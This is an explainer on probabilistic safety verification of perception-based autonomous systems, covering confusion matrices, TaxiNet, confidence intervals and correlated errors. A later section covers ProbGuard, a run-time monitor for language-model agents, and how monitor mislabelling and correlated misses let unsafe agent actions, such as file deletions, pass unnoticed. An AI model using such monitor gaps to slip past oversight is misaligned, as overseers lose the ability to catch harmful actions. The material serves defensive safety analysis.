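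Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a short algorithm for the fourth step. It goes through every state s and every possible verdict y, finds the next state s′, and adds the probability of y to the transition from s to s′:

P(s → s′) = Σ P(y | true class in s), summed over all verdicts y that lead from s to s′.

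The size of the table depends on the number of classes and verdicts, so a larger network doesn't make the calculation any harder.

With two classes, the third step produces the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, neither of which depends on how common each class was in the test data. The model uses the controller and dynamics to compute how often the system enters each state.

### Three chances to see an obstacle

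Suppose a delivery robot is three steps away from a place where there may be an obstacle. It takes a picture at each step. If the detector flags an obstacle, the robot brakes and waits for a person to check. Otherwise it moves one step forward. With a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the table is:

| True class | Flagged (robot brakes) | Passed (robot moves on) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 0.05 |
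| No obstacle | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If there is an obstacle, the robot is still moving after one step with probability 0.05 and after two steps with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. It hits the obstacle on the third step with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If there is no obstacle, it stops needlessly with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

Now suppose the robot meets three separate obstacles, one at each step, and has only one chance to see each. When it brakes in time, someone removes the obstacle and the robot continues. The detector still has miss rate b and the controller is the same, but the probability of at least one collision is now 1 − (1 − b)³ instead of b³.

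| Miss rate | Collision, one obstacle and three chances | Collision, three obstacles and one chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the miss rate makes a collision eight times as likely for the first robot and at most twice as likely for the second. At a miss rate of 5%, the second robot is over 1,000 times as likely to crash as the first, so the miss rate alone is little help in judging whether a robot is safe.

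Both formulas assume that the detector's errors at successive steps are independent given the true state. Any Markov chain built this way makes that assumption, because its probabilities depend only on the current state. But three pictures of the same obstacle, taken moments apart, look similar. If the detector misses all three whenever it misses the first, the first robot crashes with probability 5%, 400 times the calculated figure.

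### The car and the pedestrian

Badithela and colleagues simulate a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. The detector reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop before cell 56.

The car's speed is the number of cells it covers in one step, and it can change by at most one per step. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the controller tries to stop the car in cell 56. When it reports an object, the car slows to a speed of 1, and when it reports nothing, the car accelerates to its maximum speed.

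For one set of calculations, they used an invented matrix in which the detector recognises a pedestrian 10 times out of 15, reports an object twice and reports nothing three times. A car that starts at a speed of 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance it has. It therefore has to slow down at every step. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both have that effect, but only "pedestrian" makes the car stop at the last one. The probability that it stops correctly is

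(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints this product as 0.895, ten times too high. A car with a maximum speed of 1 depends on one reading, right before cell 56, so it stops correctly two-thirds of the time. In general, slower cars did better at stopping for pedestrians because they had more time to recover from mistakes.

### Why higher recall can make the system worse

Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises, or one minus the miss rate. Developers of safety-critical systems often try to maximise it, which usually lowers precision, the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct. When Badithela and colleagues raised recall and lowered precision, the car stopped for pedestrians more often, but also stopped more often when there was no pedestrian. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, concludes that maximising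 pedestrian recall might not make the whole system safer.

For example, suppose an engineer lowers the threshold of the delivery robot's detector, so that the miss rate falls from 10% to 5% and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. If the robot has three chances to see an obstacle, its probability of hitting it falls from 0.1% to 0.0125%, but its probability of stopping needlessly when there is no obstacle rises from 14.3% to 27.1%. If 1% of trips have an obstacle and a needless stop counts as a failure, the total failure probability rises from 14.1% to 26.8%.

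This argument depends on treating a needless stop as a failure. If only collisions matter, the lower threshold is better for the robot. A needless stop can be dangerous on a fast road, so it may well belong in the safety requirements, but few people would consider it as bad as hitting a pedestrian. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) describes the result more cautiously, as a trade-off between requirements. Engineers can compute the probability of each failure separately and decide how much each matters.

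Higher recall can also make the car worse at stopping for pedestrians, because recall ignores what the detector reports when it misses one. For the car that starts at a speed of 10, mistaking a pedestrian for an object does no harm until the last step. Reporting nothing even once means that the car can't stop in time. The following detectors have similar recall but very different results:

| Pedestrians recognised | Reported as an object | Reported as nothing | Car stops correctly |
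|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 66.7% | 13.3% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 2.8% |

The last detector has the highest recall, but the car stops correctly with it less than a third as often as with the original detector in the second row, so an engineer who compared only recall would choose the wrong one.

### Counting what the controller acts on

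The 2021 matrices were invented. For *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), the same researchers ran a real detector, the image-recognition network YOLOv3, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Within 10 metres of the car, the detector recognised 31 of 152 pedestrians and reported nothing for the other 121.

An ordinary confusion matrix counts each of those pedestrians separately. But if five people are waiting at a crossing, the car needs to detect only one of them to stop. Badithela and colleagues therefore propose a proposition-labelled matrix, whose classes are the statements that the controller acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian". In 101 camera frames, there was at least one pedestrian within 10 metres, and the detector reported a pedestrian in 27 of them. It was correct for 27% of these frames, but detected only 20%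 of individual pedestrians.

They also make a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. As the car moves, the model switches to the matrix for the pedestrian's current distance. A single matrix for all distances would apply the error rates for faraway pedestrians to decisions made just before the crossing. Using separate matrices roughly doubled the probability that a slow car met its requirements.

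Even so, that probability was only about 20% for a car with a maximum speed of 1. The detector recognised a similar share of nearby pedestrians, as expected when the result depends on a single reading near the crossing. Badithela and colleagues note that the detector used only one camera and had been trained on different data, and that the analysis did not track objects between frames. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the car almost always met its requirements when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

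They describe the new matrices as less conservative because both raised the calculated probability of success. Separate matrices could lower that probability with a different detector, such as one that was worse at recognising people very close to the car. The better reason to use them is that they match the situations in which the car makes its decisions.

The thesis chapter repeats the measurements with a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Distance made much less difference for this detector, which recognised 64% of pedestrians within 10 metres and 60% of those between 31 and 40 metres away.

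But LiDAR covers every direction, so "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" is a bad class to count. The detector would be marked correct if it detected someone behind the car and missed someone in front. The chapter therefore divides each band into patches about as wide as a car and checks the detector's output in each patch. The detector's score is lower this way, but more relevant to a controller that has to decide whether the road ahead is clear.

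### Guiding aircraft with TaxiNet

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a confusion matrix to study an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. On 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, the average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

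TaxiNet's estimates are continuous, so Păsăreanu and colleagues first divided them into classes. Position has five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, covering 8 metres on either side of the centre line. Heading has three bands of about 23 degrees, which correspond to straight, left (negative angles) and right (positive angles). The matrix for heading, converted to percentages, is:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
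|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

TaxiNet classifies 70% of the images correctly overall, but its accuracy differs greatly between left and right headings. When the plane is heading right, TaxiNet classifies the image correctly only 51.6% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

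At each step, the model draws the estimated heading from this matrix and the estimated position from a similar one. The controller then decides how to steer, and the dynamics give the plane's next position and heading. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent. One matrix covering all 15 combinations of position and heading would avoid this simplification, but it would need enough images of every combination.

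Boeing specified two safety properties. The plane must not leave the taxiway, which means going more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. In the language of the model checker PRISM, the questions are

P=? [F |position error| > 8 m]

P=? [F |heading error| > 35°]

where "P=?" asks for a probability and "F" means "eventually". The plane starts on the centre line with a straight heading. The model covers a limited number of steps because the system only steers between waypoints that a separate planner has chosen.

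Păsăreanu and colleagues present the failure probabilities as graphs. A hand calculation from the code in the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), gives about 0.9% for leaving the taxiway and 1.7% for turning too far within three control steps. Both are much lower than the 32.5% chance of misreading a straight heading. One wrong reading usually doesn't cause a failure, because the controller can correct the plane's course after the next reading.

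### Adding a run-time check

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check meant to catch images that TaxiNet would misread. They extracted rules from the network that link patterns of neuron activity to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of these patterns, it fails the check and the system takes another picture. After a set number of failures in a row, the system stops and hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

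Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues built new confusion matrices from only those images because the controller would no longer act on the others. With the check, the same hand calculation gives about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far, roughly half the earlier figures.

The system very rarely has to hand over control in the model, where each new picture fails independently with probability 17.9%. The chance of three failures in a row is therefore about 0.6%, and the chance of five is about 0.02%. These estimates are probably too optimistic. If a picture fails because the taxiway is dark, another taken a moment later will probably fail too.

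PRISM evaluated the first property over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities because its system was at an early stage. The company began retraining TaxiNet after seeing the confusion matrices. This seems a sensible way to use the results, since the matrices show which errors are common and the model shows how much safer the plane would be if they became rarer.

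The TaxiNet study analyses an existing controller. It grew out of DeepDECS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that constructs a controller with safety guarantees for a system that uses a neural network for perception.

### When the test images do not match the run

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent, representative samples of what the camera will see in operation, and that the distribution of those images stays the same over time.

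The images have to be representative within each class as well as overall. The class for a right heading covers about 12 to 35 degrees, and TaxiNet may be more accurate at some of these angles than others. If a good controller keeps the plane near 12 degrees, the error rate measured across the whole class could be wrong even on the same taxiway in the same light. Narrower classes would reduce this problem, and Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to try them.

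Lighting strongly affected TaxiNet's accuracy. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among dark images where the plane was on the centre line and heading straight, it classified the heading as left 621 times and as straight 499 times. Much of the 30.4% in the original matrix therefore probably came from dark images.

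Watson and colleagues then built a separate matrix for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the plane would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps. They assumed at least a 90% chance that it started on the centre line with a straight heading, and used the worst case consistent with that assumption.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
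| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix gives a failure probability ten times too high for a bright run and just over half the correct value for a dark one. Using it amounts to assuming that the light can change at random with every picture, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark. Errors therefore come in long streaks, which the single matrix can't represent. Separate matrices solve this for lighting, but engineers would have to identify any other important condition, such as rain or snow, and collect labelled images of it.

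Each division also leaves fewer images for estimating each probability. Even in the original data, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. But zero errors in 2,101 images is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.14%.

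## Allowing for uncertainty in the confusion matrix

A model checker treats the probabilities in a confusion matrix as exact, but engineers estimate them from a limited number of images. Suppose the delivery robot's detector catches all 50 obstacles in a test. The measured miss rate is zero, so the model gives a collision probability of zero, however many obstacles the robot meets. But the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate is 5.8%. At that rate, a robot that meets three obstacles and has one chance to detect each would hit at least one 16.5% of the time.

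Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, warn that point estimates like this can lead to invalid engineering decisions. They note that practitioners in medicine and civil engineering reduce this risk by computing confidence intervals, which software engineers rarely do.

A confidence interval only accounts for the limited number of test images. There is another source of error, because each true class, or cell, covers many different situations. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles at the near end of a cell and 19% at the far end, and averages 10% over the test images. If the robot always takes its picture from the far end, its miss rate is 19%. Collecting more test images would only make the 10% estimate more precise. TaxiNet had this problem with lighting, because each of its cells mixed bright and dark images.

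### TaxiNet's zero counts

TaxiNet's matrices for position and heading have 34 entries, nine of which are zero. Two of the zeros are for planes in the leftmost band of the taxiway. In 398 images of such planes, TaxiNet never placed one to the right of the centre line, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. The mistake would be dangerous because the controller responds to "right" by steering left, which would take the plane off the taxiway.

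There were no such mistakes in 398 images, so the 95% upper bound on their probability is 0.75%. For a plane in that band with a straight heading, using this bound in the model's code raises the probability of leaving the taxiway on the next move from about 0.8% to 1.3%.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* cites the zeros as a sign that TaxiNet does not confuse left with right, but the zeros for the far-left band are weak evidence of this. The same table shows that TaxiNet classified 4 of the 2,693 images taken slightly left of centre as right of centre. At that error rate, a set of 398 images, the number in the far-left band, would contain no such mistake 55% of the time.

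### Confidence intervals for the whole system

The TaxiNet study also used FACT, a model checker that computes a confidence interval for the probability of system failure. Alasmari and colleagues describe the method in three stages:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each unknown transition probability from the observed counts.
2. Derive an algebraic formula for the system's failure probability in terms of those unknowns, such as 1 − (1 − b)³ for the robot with three obstacles.
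3. Find the lowest and highest values the formula can take within the intervals.

Sometimes the interval is too wide to show whether the system meets its requirement. In one of Alasmari and colleagues' examples, a web server must succeed at least 92% of the time, and the 99% interval for its success rate is 76% to 98%. Their tool then chooses which components to test further, based partly on how strongly each one affects the result and how much it costs to test.

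For TaxiNet, a full analysis would include an unknown probability even for transitions with a zero count, giving 26 unknowns in total. With that many, FACT could analyse only the heading property, without the run-time check and for at most three time steps. Removing the zero-count transitions left 17 unknowns and cut the running time from 141 seconds to 6. The interval hardly changed, so the researchers left those transitions out of the rest of the analysis.

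That comparison was too short to test the zeros for the far-left band. In the code, three time steps allow only two moves, and a plane that starts on the centre line needs both to reach that band, so mistakes there cannot matter until the third move.

Even with 17 unknowns, FACT could not go beyond four time steps within a two-hour limit, while PRISM had handled 30 steps almost instantly with fixed probabilities. Computing the algebraic formula and searching for its extremes both become much harder as the model grows. FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. For an event with a probability of about one in a million, the intervals did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose, possibly because of numerical problems in the optimiser.

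### Building a conservative model

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for variation inside each cell as well as for limited data. They also avoid the algebraic formula by giving the model checker ranges of probabilities directly. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with a detector that either reports the obstacle or doesn't. The method has five steps:

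1. Divide the possible states, here the distances to the obstacle, into a set S of bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the detector reports the obstacle and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability, at confidence 1 − δ/|S|.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data. Widen each bin's interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across that bin.
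4. Combine these ranges with a model of the controller and the car's motion. The result is an interval Markov decision process, which has ranges in place of exact transition probabilities.
5. Ask the model checker for the lowest probability of avoiding a collision that is consistent with the ranges.

The confidence level in step 2 comes from the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate error probabilities. With 20 bins and an overall confidence level of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/20, or 0.25%, so each needs 99.75% confidence. If each had only 95% confidence and the errors were independent, all 20 might be correct only 36% of the time.

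The higher confidence level widens the intervals moderately. If the detector catches the obstacle in all 200 images in a bin, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.8% for the two-sided 95% interval and 3.3% for the 99.75% interval. About 1.8 times as many images, also with no misses, would bring the limit back to 1.8%.

Step 3 is needed because the interval from step 2 covers only the average detection probability in the bin. Suppose the true probability falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, and the interval for the average is 46% to 54%. The probability of detecting a car at either end of the bin is outside this interval. The curve changes by 24 percentage points across the bin, so the widened interval is 22% to 78%. This is wider than the true range because the average could be close to either end of that range.

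In step 4, the model must also allow for several possible next states, since cars in the same bin can have slightly different positions and speeds. The model checker covers every possible next state together with every probability in the ranges. Even a small range of error rates can lead to a wide range of collision probabilities. For example, if the delivery robot's miss rate is between 3% and 8% at each of three looks, its probability of hitting a single obstacle is between 0.0027% and 0.051%, a 19-fold difference.

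### The theorem and its unproved premise

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the car's true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values from the model. The proof requires the model of the controller and motion to include everything the real car can do. It also assumes that, in every bin, the fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection probability:

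max LR(x) − min LR(x) ≥ max P(x) − min P(x), for x in the bin,

where LR is the fitted curve and P(x) is the true detection probability at distance x.

They report that this premise largely held in their case studies, but they do not prove it and leave its theory to future work. The premise could easily fail for a real detector. A logistic curve of distance either always rises or always falls, so if a detector works well at 20 and 30 metres but badly at 25, the curve may be almost flat where the true probability drops sharply.

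Widening by distance would not solve TaxiNet's problem with light either. If light is not part of the state, P(x) is an average over bright and dark images, and on a dark day every detection probability could be lower than the model allows. Watson and colleagues avoid this by using a separate matrix for each lighting condition.

### Two braking tests

In the first test, Cleaveland and colleagues simulated a detector whose true detection probability was exactly a logistic function of distance. In the second, they used the neural network YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 detector outputs from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true collision probability between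 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. A system that crashes this often can still be used to check whether the analysis gives the right answer.

They compared the full method with three simpler ones, by checking whether each model's range contained the measured probability of avoiding a collision:

| Model | Simulated detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width | At every bin width |
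| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Measured detection rates alone | Similar, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve alone | Almost the same as using the true probabilities | Not with small bins |

The last row shows the danger of testing a method on data that suit it. Intervals from the curve alone worked very well when the true probabilities followed a logistic curve, but they were unreliable for YOLO11, whose probabilities need not follow one.

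The full method was more cautious than it needed to be in these tests. With the simulated detector, the range still contained the measured probability when Cleaveland and colleagues applied only 70% of the widening. But the theorem does not cover the reduced widening, and nobody could know in advance whether 70% would be enough for a new detector.

The CARLA confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the images as independent. Each run produced about 360 images, or roughly one every 0.6 metres, so a 5-metre bin contains eight or nine consecutive images from each run. These probably contain less information than the same number of independent images. The widening may have compensated for this in CARLA, but the theorem does not show that it would elsewhere.

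### How large to make the bins

Large bins contain more images, which makes the confidence intervals narrower, but the detection probability changes more across each bin, so the intervals need more widening. Small bins have the opposite problem. Using more bins also requires a higher confidence level for each one.

Suppose engineers test the simulated detector on 50 metres of road, with 100 images per metre and 95% confidence overall. The fitted curve is correct, and the detector reports the obstacle in half the images in a bin centred on 35 metres.

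| Bin width | Images in the bin | Confidence interval | After widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 46% to 54% | 21% to 79% |
| 5 m | 500 | 44% to 56% | 31% to 69% |
| 2 m | 200 | 39% to 61% | 34% to 66% |
| 1 m | 100 | 34% to 66% | 31% to 69% |
| 0.5 m | 50 | 26% to 74% | 25% to 75% |

Bins of about 2 metres give the narrowest final range here. With more images, the best width would be smaller.

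Bin size also affects how accurately the model represents movement. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that had to reach a target on a square map. The guaranteed probability of success was 3.6% with bins 1 unit wide, 6.7% with bins of 0.8 units, 69.5% with 0.75 and 99.98% with 0.5. The agent reached the target in every test run under its normal conditions, so the low guarantees probably arose because the larger bins allowed movements the real agent could never make. An engineer who gets a low guarantee should therefore try smaller bins before concluding that the system is unsafe.

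Peper and colleagues state their result as two nested probabilities: with 95% confidence in the data, a run is safe with at least some probability, such as 69%. Their algorithm divides the 5% chance of error among the possible sensor estimates at each state but not among the 576 states, so we could expect up to about 29 states to have at least one wrong interval. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that appear in the data, so the problem with zero counts returns. A union bound over all states and all possible estimates would fix both problems but widen the intervals.

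### Learning a model of an agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to predict when an agent built from a language model is about to do something unsafe, such as a household agent leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs and builds a Markov chain from the counts. While the agent works, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

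To avoid treating unobserved transitions as impossible, Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that makes sense in the domain. For TaxiNet's left headings, this would change the estimated probability of reading "right" from 0 in 2,101 to 1 in 2,104, or 0.05%. That estimate is more sensible than zero, but it isn't an upper bound. The upper bound at 95% confidence would be 0.14%.

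Under the sampling guarantee, the model's safety probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues calculate that household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs for ε = 10 percentage points and 95% confidence.

For driving, the added counts make the required number of runs impractically large. A car usually stays in the same state from one moment to the next, so whether it arrives or crashes depends on very rare transitions. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving safely and the same chance of crashing, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually crashes with probability 50%. If the estimated chance of crashing at each step is 2 in 100,000, the calculated probability rises to 67%. Wang and colleagues therefore use the raw counts for driving. This requires only 185 to 1,016 runs but again treats unobserved transitions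 as impossible.

The ProbGuard experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee did not apply to any of the models tested. ProbGuard still reduced a household agent's unsafe behaviour from 40.6% to 14.1% by warning it of the risk and letting it reconsider, though the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in such agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

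### Adding mistakes in labelling the states

Even with enough runs, ProbGuard's guarantee covers only errors in estimating the transitions. Wang and colleagues say it does not cover errors from an inadequate choice of states. The guarantee also depends on the monitor identifying each state correctly. In the driving experiments, the states came from the perception modules of Apollo, a self-driving system, so a mistake by those modules would make the monitor assign the wrong state to the car.

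Suppose 10% of an agent's runs are unsafe, and a learned classifier labels each state as safe or unsafe. If it flags no states in a fifth of the unsafe runs and raises no false alarms, only 8% of runs will appear unsafe. Recording more runs would make the developer more confident in this underestimate.

The joint-miss bound can correct this for whole runs. Suppose the classifier flags 80 of 1,000 random runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 9.6% on the flagged rate. People then check another 300 random runs and find six unsafe runs that the classifier never flagged, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9% on the joint miss probability. At most 13.5% of runs are therefore unsafe, with at least 90% confidence by the union bound.

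This limits the overall rate of unsafe runs, but the monitor can't use it to estimate how dangerous the current state is. Adding the 3.9% to ProbGuard's prediction would not work, because labelling mistakes also make the Markov chain less reliable. If the classifier sometimes labels the stove as off when it is on, what happens after "stove off, agent outside" depends on whether the stove is really off. Earlier observations may help determine that, but a Markov chain uses only the current state.

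A better model would keep the true state and the classifier's verdict separate, as the TaxiNet model does. It would need probability ranges for the transitions between true states and for the verdicts in each state. The developer could allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of these two sets of ranges, divide that among the ranges in the set, and use the model checker to compute the worst case. People would have to label the true state at every step of many complete runs. The monitor would also have to account for every true state that could have produced the verdicts so far, because it receives only the verdicts during operation.

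## From one decision to a whole run

A coding agent or a delivery robot may make a thousand decisions in one run, and people usually want to know whether anything will go wrong during it. The chance of that depends on whether misses tend to happen in the same runs, as well as on the joint miss probability of a single decision.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose each of 1,000 decisions has a joint miss probability of 0.0001. The probability that the run contains at least one missed violation depends on how the misses are related:

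| Relationship between misses | Calculation | At least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (union bound) | 1,000 × 0.0001 | at most 10% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9.5% |
| Streaks of ten on average | about 0.1/10 | about 1% |
| Completely dependent | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The union bound holds however the misses are related, and it is exact if no run contains two misses. Assuming independence lowers the figure by only half a percentage point, so an engineer gains little from it. The gap is larger for long runs, and with 10,000 decisions the union bound is 100% while assuming independence gives 63%.

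The expected number of misses is 0.1 per run in every row. Under complete dependence, one run in 10,000 contains a thousand misses and the others contain none. If each miss leaks one customer's record, the average number of leaked records is the same in all four cases, so dependence makes the system safer only if the first miss in a run does most of the harm.

The 0.0001 also has to hold for the decisions the system actually faces at each step. An early mistake can lead an agent into situations that were rare in the calibration data. If the joint miss probability varies from step to step, the union bound is the sum of the values for each step.

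### When failure takes several misses

Dependence between errors is harmful in systems that fail only when several things go wrong together. For the delivery robot with three chances to see an obstacle, complete dependence raises the risk of a collision from 0.0125% to 5%. The run-time check in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* has a 0.6% chance of rejecting three images in a row, but this becomes 17.9% if the second and third images always get the same result as the first. A vote over twelve images of one scene has the same weakness. If nothing is known about the dependence, the only safe upper bound on the chance that every look fails is the failure probability of the most reliable single look, so the extra looks do not lower the bound.

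*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker remembers objects that the detector saw earlier. The tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in all 14 frames of a given stretch is 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 in ten billion. If the overall miss rate is still 20% but each miss is followed by another with probability 90%, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.9¹³, or 5.1%.

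*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulated driving. A car that detected the vehicle ahead in only a small share of frames could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. Raising the detection frequency above about 75% did not reduce collisions further.

A safety argument must therefore connect errors on single frames to dangerous sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a template for such arguments, requires a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of the frame errors. The expression may differ between driving conditions, because the errors may be related differently in each. The simplest expression multiplies the frame error rates together, which is valid only if there is a justification for treating the errors as independent.

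### Why errors come in streaks

Successive camera frames show the same pedestrian in the same light through the same dirty lens. A trained network usually classifies nearly identical images the same way, so a second frame adds little information.

*TRIM* (2026), a study of a run-time monitor for 3D object detection, suggests that extra frames add little independent evidence. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of the cases it should flag, its false-alarm rate was 82.6% with one frame and 77.4% with eight. If the eight frames had supplied independent evidence of equal quality, and the scores had followed normal distributions, the rate would have fallen to about 36%. Part of the gap may be because the monitor used the extra frames poorly.

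Turns in a conversation are related for a different reason. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in a position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that each step of a language-model agent depends on the context before it. A classifier that reads the transcript depends on that context too. If it mistakes something in the third turn for the user's permission to delete files, it will probably pass every later deletion.

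Errors can also be more common when they are most dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates a vehicle's failure rate by multiplying its perception error rate by the probability of being in a dangerous traffic situation, assuming the two are independent. For a detector that errs once every 100 hours in a car that spends 1% of its time in dangerous situations, this gives one failure every 10,000 hours. But if heavy rain both causes detector errors and makes traffic dangerous, so that half of the errors happen in dangerous situations, the car fails once every 200 hours.

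### What this does to a Markov model

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) writes the probability of a whole run as a product of perception probabilities, each of which depends only on the state just before it. Markov models built from a confusion matrix do the same. If the state leaves out whatever makes errors come in streaks, the model spreads the errors too evenly over time. It then overstates the risk when one miss is enough to cause failure and understates it when failure requires several misses.

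Probability ranges do not solve this problem, because they allow for uncertainty about the miss rate but not for streaks of misses. In the model that Cleaveland and colleagues use, the detector's output depends on the current state and that step's noise, and the controller has no memory. With a miss rate between 3% and 8%, the delivery robot's chance of hitting an obstacle after three looks is at most about 0.051% in such a model. If the detector always gives all three pictures the same result, the chance could be as high as 8%.

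One remedy is to add the cause of the streaks to the state, as Watson and colleagues did with lighting. Another is to add the previous verdict, so the model can use a miss probability of 90% after a miss and 2.5% after a detection. Engineers would have to estimate those two numbers from many separate labelled sequences, and the model would still be wrong if errors depended on anything before the previous verdict.

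A false independence assumption can also be merely wasteful. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examines a robot that keeps a set of possible states of the world and assumes that its errors about different features are independent. When the errors were strongly correlated, the probability it assigned to the set was still within 4.4 percentage points of the true value, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. The experiment covered several features at one moment, so it is only weak evidence about successive frames.

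### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can avoid modelling the dependence inside a run by treating the whole run as one example. They give each run a single score, such as the highest alarm score it reaches, and apply the conformal threshold algorithm to runs instead of decisions. The guarantee requires a new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the thousand decisions within a run can depend on one another in any way.

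Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* to warn test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. In their simulations, a pilot pushes the rudder fully one way for a second and then fully the other way, in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alert must come at least 0.25 seconds before that. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares it with states from earlier safe and unsafe runs.

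Feldman and colleagues calibrated on 50 unsafe runs, using the moment 0.25 seconds before the failure in each. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs that get no timely alert. In tests with 10 such calibration sets and 500 further runs, the average miss rate stayed below the target. The method doesn't limit false alarms, which they measured separately. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest target it can meet is 1/51, or about 2%.

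This guarantee also requires the real aircraft to resemble a random draw from the range of aircraft in the simulator. That is hard to check, since the purpose of a test flight is to find out how the aircraft handles.

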